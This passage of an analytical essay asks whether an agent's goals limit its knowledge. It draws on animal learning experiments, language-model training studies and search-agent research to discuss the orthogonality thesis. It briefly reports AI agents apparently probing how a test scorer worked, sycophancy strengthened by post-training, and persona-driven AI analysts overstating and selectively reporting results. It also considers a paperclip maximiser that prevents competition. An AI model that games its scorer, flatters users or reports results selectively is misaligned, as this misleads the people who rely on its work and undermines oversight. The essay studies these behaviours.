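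Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, give the best evidence for the standard picture, in which the map stays the same when the goal changes. They recorded from rats that ran through the same maze with different sets of goals. The activity of many neurons at a given moment can be described as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Changes in the rat's position moved this point in some directions, and changes in its goals moved it in another, largely at right angles to them. The maps for different goals therefore stayed aligned, and the goal worked more like a label on the map than a change to it.

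However, the rats all knew the same maze and had to use it for every set of goals, so they had good reason to keep one map. The result is compatible with the 2019 findings if the brain keeps a shared map and adjusts its detail locally, though nobody has tested both in the same animals. None of the recordings measured the errors the animals would have made if tested on the rest of the maze.

### Learning traps

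The gambler who never tries arm B still has accurate odds for it, but people often form a false belief and then avoid the evidence against it. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this a learning trap, a false belief that persists despite extensive experience.

In one task, people repeatedly choose whether to take or avoid an item. Taking most items earns a point, but taking an item with two particular features, such as being both blue and square, loses a point. People who avoid an item earn nothing and don't learn whether taking it would have earned or lost a point.

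Suppose that half of the items are blue and half are square, independently. The average score per item is then:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take everything | 0.50 |
| Avoid everything blue | 0.50 |
| Avoid only blue squares | 0.75 |

Someone who loses a point on a blue square may notice only the colour and start avoiding everything blue. Everything she then takes earns a point, so her experience seems to confirm the rule. Blue circles would also have earned her points, but she never takes one because she believes she would almost certainly lose a point.

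When people saw only the results of the items they took, most ended up using one feature. When the researchers also showed them how many points the avoided items would have given, most used both. People were therefore able to learn the correct rule, but they lacked the data because collecting it seemed likely to lose them points. Limited attention also contributed, since a person who had noticed both features at the start would have had less reason to avoid blue circles.

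This experiment is the clearest laboratory case of goals leading people to wrong answers, not just leaving them without answers. But every participant had the same goal, to earn points, so the effect of that goal is an inference. Someone rewarded for describing the rule correctly would have had a reason to take a few blue circles to check.

Children fall into the trap less often. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies with a similar task, in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true rule better, even though adults have better memories and better control of their attention. Children may care less about points or more about finding things out, which would mean they had a different goal. Or they may just choose more haphazardly. Both explanations fit the result, but only the first supports the claim that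 goals affect knowledge.

### Learning without a reward

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the standard evidence that animals learn things their goals do not require. *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching summary of the experiment, describes three groups of hungry rats. One group found food at the end of a maze every day, one never did, and one found food only from the eleventh day. For ten days the third group made many more errors than the first and improved only a little. Once food appeared, the third group quickly matched the first and even did slightly better.

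The unfed rats had apparently been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning. In terms of the standard picture, the experimenters changed the reward function and the rats used a world model they already had. The bounded-agent objection is wrong about rats if it implies that an animal with no use for a maze learns nothing about it.

It is less certain that the rats had no use for the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the claim that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement. The unfed rats improved a little before the food came, so something may have been rewarding them, such as being let out of the maze at the end. Tolman later argued that rats build a "cognitive map", and textbooks often present this as the moment psychology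 turned from behaviour to the mind. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disagrees and reads Tolman's 1948 paper as one side of an argument among behaviourists. Neither criticism overturns the finding that unfed rats had learned the way.

Where animals go affects what they learn without a reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which rats explored a maze for five days without food. For one group, each trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later appear. A second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed the rats from wherever they were. Once food was added, the first group learned fastest, and the second group still did better than rats that had never explored the maze.

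Sutherland and Linggard found something similar in a pool with a hidden platform. Rats that had already been on the platform in the position used for the test found it quickly. Rats that had practised with the platform in a different position were at first slower than rats that had never seen the pool, but overtook those rats once they had found the new position. Their earlier knowledge was partly wrong for the new goal but still useful.

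Menezes and colleagues explain these results with the successor representation, a kind of world model that stores, for each place, how often the agent can expect to visit every other place from there. Later visits count for less. To find the value of a place, the agent multiplies its expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*)

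The visits *M* contain no information about reward, so an agent can learn them without a goal and combine them with any *R* later. But they depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a road leads from home to a fork, with the quarry one step up the left branch, and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before. An agent that turns left one time in ten has *M* = 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for the quarry. If a reward of 5 appears there, the agent estimates the value of setting out from home at about 0.4. An agent that had turned left half the time would estimate it at about 2.0, and going straight to the quarry is worth about 4.1. Both agents can correct their estimates with practice, but the first starts with a larger error.

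The researchers simulated agents that explored for 50 unrewarded trials and then had 50 trials with a reward. As in the rats, exploration that ended at the future reward location helped more than random exploration, exploration that ended in the wrong place, or no exploration. So even knowledge gained without reward can reflect a goal, if a goal shaped the agent's movements. Karn and Munn chose where the trials ended in their experiment, but in ordinary life an animal's own needs would usually determine where its exploration ends.

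Reward can also affect which past experiences people remember. In *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward*, people searched mazes for a reward and saw an everyday object in each square. The objects had nothing to do with the reward, and nobody had told people to expect a memory test. A day later, they remembered many of the objects, but they remembered those closest to the reward best, including ones they had passed before they knew where it was. Reward also affected their results on a surprise test of where the objects had been.

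### Curiosity

Animals also explore when there is no obvious reward. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021) describes an experiment in which ten thirsty mice could enter a large branching maze with water at the end of one branch. Another ten mice were not thirsty and found no water there. Both groups explored the maze through the night. The thirsty mice learned the six correct turns to the water after only about ten drinks. Exploring does not prove that a mouse has a mental map, because simple rules about which way to turn next, which require no memory of the places visited, could explain most of the search.

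What the mice that weren't thirsty learned about the maze could count as off-goal knowledge, because it didn't help them eat, drink or stay safe. But if curiosity is itself a final goal, then learning the maze was what these mice wanted. Harman's Interest Condition has the same ambiguity.

The second description could make the bounded-agent objection true by definition. If an agent counts as wanting whatever it learns, no experiment could show it learning something that didn't serve its goals. A better test is whether the agent will give up something else it values to get the information. If a mouse gives up some water to look down a new corridor, and gives up more for a corridor it knows less about, then it values information as it values water. Curiosity then belongs in its reward function, and the usual value-of-information calculation applies.

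Two equally curious birdwatchers, one of whom also cycles, would probably learn much of the same geography, because both would explore the hill road out of curiosity. The more of an agent's learning comes from broad curiosity, the less its other goals affect what it knows. A good part of the independence claim therefore holds for curious agents, but not for a paperclip maximiser that has no separate wish to find things out.

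Curiosity could also be useful to an animal that doesn't know its purpose. A rat that isn't hungry today will be hungry tomorrow, and it can't know which part of its surroundings it will need. Animals that explored when they had no immediate need would do better than animals that waited. Natural selection would then have favored a temporary goal of exploring widely, which is a solution to something like the reward-free exploration problem.

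### From evolved learners to built ones

The latent-learning results show that a bounded agent can learn a lot that it doesn't need for its current reward, but not that every bounded agent will. Hunger, thirst, fear and the need for a mate each drive a rat's behavior at different times, as they did its ancestors'. An artificial agent that learns from a single reward has no such history. The simulated bacteria that only pursued their goal learned little except about the actions they preferred.

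Designers can give artificial agents an ability that evolution gave animals, which is to learn a map independently of any goal. *Endotaxis* describes a simple artificial network that does this. As the agent wanders through a maze, the network strengthens the connections between cells that stand for neighbouring places, with no reward involved. When the agent comes across water, a separate goal cell stores the network's state at that spot. Later, the goal cell responds more strongly the closer the agent is to the water, and the agent finds its way by moving wherever the response increases. The same map can serve any number of goal cells. The map is independent of the goal because somebody chose to build the network that way, and one could just as easily build an agent without this feature.

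The experiments on learning traps are probably a better guide to artificial agents that learn by acting than the gorilla experiment is. People miss the gorilla because they can't attend to everything in a scan, and a machine with more processing capacity might read every part of the image. Learning traps depend much less on capacity. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, can keep a false belief that it never tests.

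Evolution doesn't reliably produce open-minded learners. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that when people quickly change animals' surroundings, the animals may start to approach toxic or dangerous things or avoid useful ones, and that learning often can't correct these errors. An animal that eats something mildly toxic gets sick and has a chance to learn, but one that avoids a safe new food gets no sign of its mistake and can go on making it indefinitely.

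## Evidence from language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. In later stages, called post-training, they teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

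This order makes language models the hardest case for the bounded-agent objection. The birdwatcher never saw the quarry because her goal kept her away from it, but a language model's developers choose its pretraining text, and they include both birdwatchers' diaries and cyclists' route notes. The model resembles Solomonoff's predictor in that its predictions don't alter the data it learns from. It also learns most of what it will know before anyone trains it to be helpful, so helpfulness cannot have guided that learning. Pretraining is a little like reward-free exploration, except that the model learns from text about the world instead of acting in it.

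Language models can still learn the consequences of actions from text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that next-word prediction was not designed for this, but that the text is full of events, actions and their consequences. What the model learns depends on which word it has to predict. If a diary says that its writer left the reed beds by the upper path and came out at the lake, predicting "lake" teaches the model about transition probabilities, meaning how likely an action is to lead to each outcome. Predicting "upper" in a diary that says she wanted to get to the lake and so took the upper path teaches the model which action to take to reach a goal.

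The goals of the people who wrote a language model's training text affect what the text contains. For example, people may never have written down which of two local streets is steeper. But the writers had many different goals, so a model that has to predict what birdwatchers, cyclists and surveyors write must be right about more than any one of them needs to be.

### What next-word prediction rewards

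Next-word prediction has its own reward function, so it is not a neutral way to learn about the world. The penalty for each word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is 1 bit if *p* is one half, about 10 bits if *p* is one in a thousand, and zero if *p* is 1. Since a network has a fixed number of parameters, the best use of them is whatever reduces the total penalty most.

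Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, use two facts to show what this favours. Text indicates whether a person is alive far more often than where someone died. Suppose 1,000 words in the training text depend on whether a minor poet is alive, because the writer has to choose between "is" and "was", and two words name the city where she died, which could be any of 1,000 cities.

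| Fact | Words it helps predict | Bits saved per word | Total bits saved | Bits needed to store it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she is alive | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Where she died | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Each bit of storage saves 1,000 bits if the network uses it for the first fact and 2 if it uses it for the second. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network doesn't store facts in separate slots. But a small network would do well to forget the city, even if that is the fact a biographer would care about most. It might do better still to remember that a certain newspaper writes "per cent" as two words, which could matter millions of times in the training text but is irrelevant to almost everyone's goals.

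So pretraining does select knowledge in the way the objection describes. Vakalis's networks likewise left out a variable that was of little use for prediction. But this selection cannot make two agents differ if they come from the same pretrained model. A paperclip maximiser and a happiness maximiser built from that model would start out ignorant of the same poet's death. The penalty shapes what the network stores whether or not the finished system wants to predict text or has any other final goal.

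### Whether models with different training converge

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) states it, networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as text and images) converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis conflicts with the idea that the training objective decides what a model stores, which implies that models with different objectives should end up different.

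*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) supports this by comparing language models with vision models. For every word in a language model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. For an image classifier, they found the direction that most favours each class of object. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately turned one model's directions into the other's, including those for words left out of the fitting. The classifier had learned without any text, but when the researchers rotated a language model's direction for an object into it, the classifier's score for that object rose above almost all the others.

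Comparisons among language models are less favourable. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used a standard similarity score that equals 1 if two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same way. Trained language models scored 0.612, while untrained ones with random parameters scored 0.864. Training therefore made the models less alike, and much of their similarity may come from their common design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that related concepts clustered together in three of them, but true synonyms did so in only one. The similarity between these models seems to reflect which words tend to occur together in text more than what the words refer to, though the researchers leave the question open.

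How much convergence researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes four studies that gave competing accounts of what the same pretrained models share, and suggests that the conflict may come from different ways of viewing the models' representations.

Even strong convergence would not refute the objection. Two models could place "lake", "pond" and "quarry" in the same arrangement and still know different things about the quarry. Most language models also share an objective and much of their text, so we would expect them to be similar if objectives shape knowledge. This similarity fits Nayebi's proof that agents with minimal memories match when they face the same tests. The agreement between a language model and a text-free classifier is harder to explain this way, but it concerns telling objects apart, not knowing what happens when somebody acts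 on them. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have largely not explored whether models converge on the results of actions.

### What later training does to stored facts

Post-training gives a model something closer to a goal, such as being helpful, and it begins after the model has learned most of its facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for its effects inside two families of small models, Llama and Mistral. Their method had three steps:

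1. Give the model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and record its internal states.
2. Give it a matching false one, such as that Seattle is in France.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one internal state with the corresponding state from the true one.

If replacing one of the model's internal states makes it lean towards calling a false statement true, the replaced state carries knowledge of the fact. Repeating this for every layer and word gives a map of where the model keeps such facts. In the Llama family, the maps of the pretrained and post-trained models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. States from the pretrained model almost always worked when inserted into the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new ways of representing facts alongside the old ones. The direction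 that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, while the direction that governs refusals changed.

These tests used simple facts, such as which country a city is in and which of two numbers is larger, and finding where a model stores facts does not guarantee that it has kept all of them. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that post-training left the parts of a model that retrieve answers essentially unchanged and strengthened the parts that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The ten strongest of these opinion-carrying parts had more than twice as much effect in the post-trained model as in the pretrained one. Training a model to please people could therefore change which answer it gives without changing which answer it has stored.

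Khalil and Mourad found a larger loss when they compared two versions of Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for a competition in which a model has to list facts from memory. The pretrained version completed unfinished sentences, while the post-trained one answered in its usual chat format.

| Fact to recall | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.96 | 0.95 |
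| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Area of a place | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| City where a person died | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Winners of an award | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 0.32 | 0.16 |

In a separate test on the areas of 100 places, the pretrained version got 88% right and the post-trained version 59%. The chat format doesn't explain the drop, because the post-trained version scored 58% when it completed the same kind of unfinished sentence as the pretrained version. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the post-trained version had forgotten facts. The previous generation of the same model and a model from another company each lost only 8 points in post-training. All these models were meant to be useful assistants, so the size of the loss probably depends more on the details of the training than on the goal.

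The post-trained model may also have kept facts that it seldom produced. Khalil and Mourad sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question, and the right area appeared at least once for 95% of places before post-training and 69% after. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, sampled 128 answers to each question. They then gave three small models, which had already been through post-training, further reinforcement learning on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No test question concerned a fact that was also in the training questions. On one set of questions, the models' accuracy rose from between 21% and 30% to between 34% and 46%. Among the questions that a model had at first got wrong, the improvement depended on how often the right answer had turned up in the 128 samples:

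| Right answers among 128 samples before training | Share of questions the model got right after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Some facts that never appeared in 128 attempts were therefore still in the network. After the training, the models often did as well with one or two attempts as they had before it with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the gap between the models before and after training had mostly closed. The training had made stored facts easier to recall and added few new ones. The design of the experiment partly ensured this result, because the training questions could not have taught the models the test answers. But the experiment shows that a reward can make a model better at recalling facts the reward never covered. The training did not help on a very hard set of questions that the models hardly ever got right.

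Other studies also found that models know more than they readily produce. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), training a model on rare facts enabled it to give common ones that it previously could not. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering lets a model give answers it otherwise effectively could not, partly because recalling related facts leads it to the right one. However, recalling a false fact while reasoning makes the final answer more likely to be wrong.

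Harman's view that implicit belief comes in degrees fits these results better than a simple division into known and unknown. Post-training seems to change how easily a model can produce what it learned in pretraining more than it changes the stored knowledge. This matters for an agent because a fact it recalls once in 128 attempts will rarely affect what it does. A goal could therefore change the knowledge an agent acts on while leaving its stored knowledge nearly intact.

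### Forgetting during later training

Post-training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. It measured the damage as the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. Across different tasks and models, accuracy fell more after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

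*RL's Razor* (2025) reached the same conclusion after training dozens of models with various settings. Models forgot more when their output probabilities moved further from those of the original model. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, while copying can push it towards answers it would never have given.

Both groups of models in that study practised the same new task, so the difference in forgetting came from the method, as did the difference between the DQN and PPO networks in the maze. A network loses an ability because training on the new task changes parameters that the ability also relies on, not because the ability is useless for its new goal, so this is not the efficient selection that the bounded-agent objection describes. The objection is right, though, that the new task doesn't reward the network for keeping abilities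 it doesn't use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) documents such losses across the usual series of training stages and reports that merging two versions of a model did not repair them.

### Agents that choose what to look up

A language model that can search documents or run commands collects some of its own data, so its goal can again affect what it learns. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to useful information they did not expect. Each task came with a complete solution placed where the agent could find it, for example in a file named as the solution. In over 90% of attempts at one set of everyday computing tasks, agents saw a note saying that a certain command would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. On tasks in a computer terminal,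 they came across the solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

One model became more likely to use the solutions it found when it had more room to reason, which suggests that it had often just failed to consider them. An agent might instead decide not to use a solution because doing so would look like cheating, in which case the restraint would itself come from a goal.

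The researchers also fine-tuned a model on two sets of tasks, a broad one and a narrow one made up only of the everyday computing tasks. Both versions then attempted those everyday tasks, with the solutions in place:

| | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the solution | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Used the solution | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Succeeded on one attempt | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Succeeded at least once in ten attempts | 69.0% | 65.8% |

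Narrow training made the agent better on a single attempt, but it made less use of unexpected information and tried less varied approaches. This is close to the bounded-agent objection, since specialising in one kind of task reduced how much the agent used the information available to it. However, the differences are small, and each figure is an average of only three training runs.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that language-model agents explore by chance, not out of curiosity. It defines a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, updates the prediction as it acts, chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve the prediction, and retains what it learns after the session ends. Few current agents meet these conditions. An agent without broad curiosity will learn mostly what its task calls for. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates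 AI systems, reported that the agents in a July security incident seemed to be driven mainly by learning how their test's scorer worked.

### Biased searches

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about invented people and events and asked ten models to search them. Some questions included a wrong suggestion. For example, a user might ask who wrote a set of tables, say she believes it was Maren Corvane, and ask the model to check. The table gives the effect of the wrong suggestion on four of the models, in percentage points, compared with the same question without one.

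| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding contrary documents | Fall in opening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | none detected | none detected |

The suggestion affected models at different stages. Luna stopped finding the contrary evidence, Qwen3-Next found most of it but opened much less, and GLM-5 opened it but was more likely to answer wrongly anyway. The suggestion did not affect Opus 5 or two other Claude models. Luna's searches tended to repeat the suggested name, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so the tool may have caused part of the bias.

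The user supplied a belief, not a goal. Xiao and Yu say that trust in the user or a tendency to agree with people could explain the results as well as confirmation bias could. Reading more did not always make the models more accurate. When Xiao and Yu told the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M2.5 both opened more of it, but Qwen3-Next became 23 points more accurate and MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate.

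They also found something like a learning trap. They gave models a record of ten earlier search steps that had led nowhere, and counted how often the models switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next always switched when it had no record. It switched 87% of the time after an equally long record of irrelevant searches, but only 23.5% of the time after the record of failed ones. Seven other models showed the same effect to a smaller degree. The effect appeared whether the record described the searches as the model's own or as someone else's, so reluctance to abandon its own work probably isn't the cause.

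Personas come closer to goals. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned views analysed the same data. Their first results were nearly identical, but their analyses grew more different as they went on, and they tended to report the ones that suited their personas. Two agents got essentially the same negative estimate for the relation between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with an anti-immigration persona took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the one with a pro-immigration persona attributed it to other differences between countries and wanted to adjust for them. The assigned views affected both which facts the agents looked for and how they interpreted the facts they shared.

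*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that conclusions shifted modestly between AI analysts whose personas differed only in whether they expected a hypothesis to be true. Other personas had a much larger effect because they led the analysts to try many versions of an analysis and overstate the results, as one would expect if wanting a result distorts an inquiry more than expecting it does. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents that saw identical numbers still reached affirmative conclusions most often when the topic fitted what they already believed. This can be reasonable, since someone with good background knowledge should use it.

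Facts also limit what a persona can do. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes models that had to judge political statements as a sympathetic or a hostile advocate. When the facts supported a statement, models playing the hostile advocate dropped the role every time. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts from four experiments on political opinion would influence ten models without personas. In one of the original experiments, people who were told they would have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. No model's answers closely followed the human pattern, although several models declined to answer so often that the comparison was impossible. A model without a persona may have no party to defend, so the result doesn't show that a real goal would have no effect.

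All of these personas were temporary instructions to models trained to follow instructions. They could bias what an agent learned in one session but not remove what it had learned in pretraining.

### Partial world models from affordances

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, ask how much of the world an agent has to model if it is competent only at some things. Their theorem extends one by Richens and colleagues, who assumed an agent good at every goal up to a certain depth. The new theorem relies on affordances, which are combinations of a state and an action in which the action achieves what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

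Take tasks that consist of at most *n* steps, and define the agent's regret on a task as the best possible chance of success minus the agent's own chance. Suppose that the probability of its regret exceeding *ζ* on a randomly chosen task is less than *δ*. The theorem then gives a way to recover an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P* from the agent's choices, and for every affordance

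Probability that |*P̂* − *P*| ≥ *φ* + *ε* is at most *ρ*^(*nε*) / (1 − *ρ*)

where *φ* = ½√((1 + *ζ*) / (*n*(1 − *ζ*))), *ρ* = 2√(*δ*(1 − *δ*)), and *ε* is any positive number. With *n* = 50, *ζ* = 0.04 and *δ* = 0.01, *φ* is about 0.07 and *ρ* about 0.2. Setting *ε* = 0.05 then gives at most a 2% chance of an error above about 0.12. Longer tasks reduce both the error and the chance of exceeding it.

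The theorem guarantees nothing about actions that are not affordances. A robot that cannot lift an anvil doesn't need to know what would happen if it dropped one. So what an agent must know depends on its abilities as well as its goals. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish intentions that depend only on the agent's body and surroundings from those that depend on its task. A robot arm can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table, but putting the red block on top of the blue one is useful only for the tower. Two robots with the same arm and different jobs would need much of the same knowledge about picking things up, but could differ in what they know about stacking.

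A second theorem explains why a partial model can be better than a full one. Suppose an agent chooses among 40 actions at each step and only one sequence of four actions solves its task. Random search through all 40 takes about 2.6 million attempts on average. If the agent considers only a shortlist of five actions at each step, and the right ones are included, it takes 625. If one of the right actions is missing, the agent never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the agent occasionally try actions outside its shortlist and adapt how often it does so. In this example, that takes at most about 30 times as many attempts as the best fixed rate would, which is still far fewer than a full search.

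They tested the idea on a simulated table, where a robot arm had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and the planner could run only four simulations. With three blocks, the averages over four runs were:

| Actions the planner considered | Search score | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | Not finished in 10 |
| Those the language model judged possible | 3.75 | 5 |
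| Those that really were possible | 5.0 | 2 |

With seven blocks, the policy from the partial model earned an average reward of 0.21, while the policy from the full model earned −0.84. In another test, a perfect simulator replaced the language model, and mistakes about which actions were possible made the planner fail badly.

The planner with the partial model and the planner with the full model used the same language model. The language model could have predicted the outcome of any action, though not always correctly, and the task determined only which outcomes the planner had it predict. The goal changed which knowledge the system used, not what it had stored. With a larger simulation budget, the planner with the full model might have caught up.

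Designers can also build this kind of selection into what a model learns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that predict, in text, the results of actions such as clicking a link or running a program. A web page can take up thousands of words, but a click usually changes only a few elements, so some developers train their models to predict only the change. This concentrates learning on the effects of the agent's actions. One comparison found that descriptions of changes worked about as well as complete pages for choosing the next few actions, but got worse fastest as plans became longer.

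## What the dependence implies for the orthogonality thesis

The evidence so far concerns how an agent's goals affect its knowledge. The birdwatcher, for example, doesn't know what the quarry looks like because her goal never takes her there. Several critics of the orthogonality thesis also start from the limits of real agents, but most of them argue that what an agent knows limits what it can want. A man who has never heard of bitterns cannot want to see one, because he lacks the idea.

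An agent's knowledge could limit its goals without its goals limiting its knowledge, or the reverse, and the two limits would cast doubt on different claims. If knowledge limits goals, some combinations of intelligence and goal may be impossible or unlikely. Goals could instead limit knowledge while leaving every combination possible, but agents with different goals would then know different things.

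### How knowledge limits goals

Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", an alternative to the orthogonality thesis, denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as the agent becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that builds on Taylor's thesis, explains that some of what we call values depends on an agent's concepts, its design and the limits of its reasoning, and so changes as its thinking improves. The names come from geometry, where movement along one of two orthogonal lines produces no movement along the other. Taylor holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, but also rejects the opposite view that all agents' final goals converge as intelligence increases.

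One of Taylor's arguments starts from the fact that no real agent can maximise expected utility in a complex environment. A limited agent's preferences fit that ideal only roughly, and they may contradict each other. Suppose the birdwatcher prefers a kingfisher photograph to a heron, a bittern to a kingfisher, and a heron to a bittern. If she owns the heron and will pay a pound for each improvement, a dealer can sell her the kingfisher, then the bittern, then the heron, leaving her with the photograph she started with and three pounds less. A more intelligent agent would probably notice the contradiction and fix its preferences. If so, goals become more consistent as intelligence rises, which Taylor counts against strong orthogonality.

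But this argument is about whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not about what they are for. An agent that consistently wants herons is as well protected from the dealer as one that consistently wants paperclips. The pressure towards consistency may also be weak. Bostrom points out that a clever bookmaker could design bets that an agent with inconsistent probabilities is sure to lose, but that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker has little to lose and may save effort by leaving its beliefs as they are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation will make them do so.

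Taylor's argument from changing concepts goes further, because it concerns the content of goals. An agent expresses its goal in the concepts it has, and learning can change those concepts. The birdwatcher wants to see as many species as she can. Then she learns that biologists sometimes define species by which birds breed together and sometimes by how much their genes differ. Two kinds of warbler on her list may be one species or two, depending on the definition. Her goal doesn't specify which definition to use, because she didn't know there was a choice when she formed it. Whichever she adopts, her goal will depend partly on what she has learned. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying a goal over from old concepts to new ones.

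Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal when its concepts change, and he treats this as a way of keeping the old goal. Taylor doubts that an agent can always keep it. In the birdwatcher's case both are partly right. She has to make a choice that her old goal left open, but she is still looking for birds whichever rule she picks. Similarly, defining a paperclip in terms of physics would probably leave some odd borderline cases, but a great many ordinary paperclips would still count.

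Yudkowsky gives an example in which an agent's form of knowledge restricts its goals much more. AIXI-*tl*, a version of AIXI with limited computation, can pursue only goals defined in terms of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Redesigning it to want large diamonds in its environment would be hard. A reader commenting on a defence of the thesis explains that this is difficult for AIXI itself because it predicts its input with programs of every kind, so no fixed part of its world model stands for a diamond. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that, for each goal, some design can pursue it.

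Other critics distinguish revealed goals from internal goals. A revealed goal is one that an outsider attributes to a creature based on what it reliably brings about, as when biologists describe an animal as trying to spread its genes. An internal goal is one that the creature represents in its own world model. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid places that are too hot or too cold, but it cannot have the internal goal of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job. Revealed goals don't have this limit, because the outsider supplies the concepts.

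The worm is a counterexample only to a version of the orthogonality thesis that its defenders had already given up, though the critics who draw this distinction think it refutes the thesis itself. Bostrom allows that an unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis sets aside any difficulty that comes from the goal itself. The critics answer, correctly, that even a superintelligence is smaller than the world it belongs to, so some concepts will always be too large for it. But this doesn't rule out the goal of making paperclips, or most of the other goals that worry people.

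In their account, natural selection gave animals internal goals, such as food and warmth, that they could represent and that usually helped them spread their genes. It shaped the animals' world models at the same time and for the same purpose. Goals and knowledge can therefore be correlated because one process produced both. A swallow wants insects and knows how to find them, but its knowledge need not come from wanting them. Finding that agents with different goals know different things therefore doesn't show by itself that the goals are responsible. The simulated bacteria are better evidence, because the researchers changed only the goal.

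*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* extends Taylor's position in a direction that she does not. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that such an agent would lose to rivals in a competitive world. As its knowledge of physics grew, it would have to keep translating between that physics and the everyday idea of a bent wire, while a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not. This burden looks small, though. A definition of a paperclip that satisfied a physicist might fill a book, but an agent able to run the world's factories would have to know far more than that. A small disadvantage might still decide a long contest between equals, but the essay admits that an agent with a simple goal might win early and then prevent further competition.

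### Why an agent with one goal is cheaper

*Orthogonality is expensive* is closer to the bounded-agent objection because it argues from an AI's goals to what the AI knows. It separates orthogonality in design, meaning that one could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one AI could switch to any goal while operating. Its argument concerns only orthogonality at runtime.

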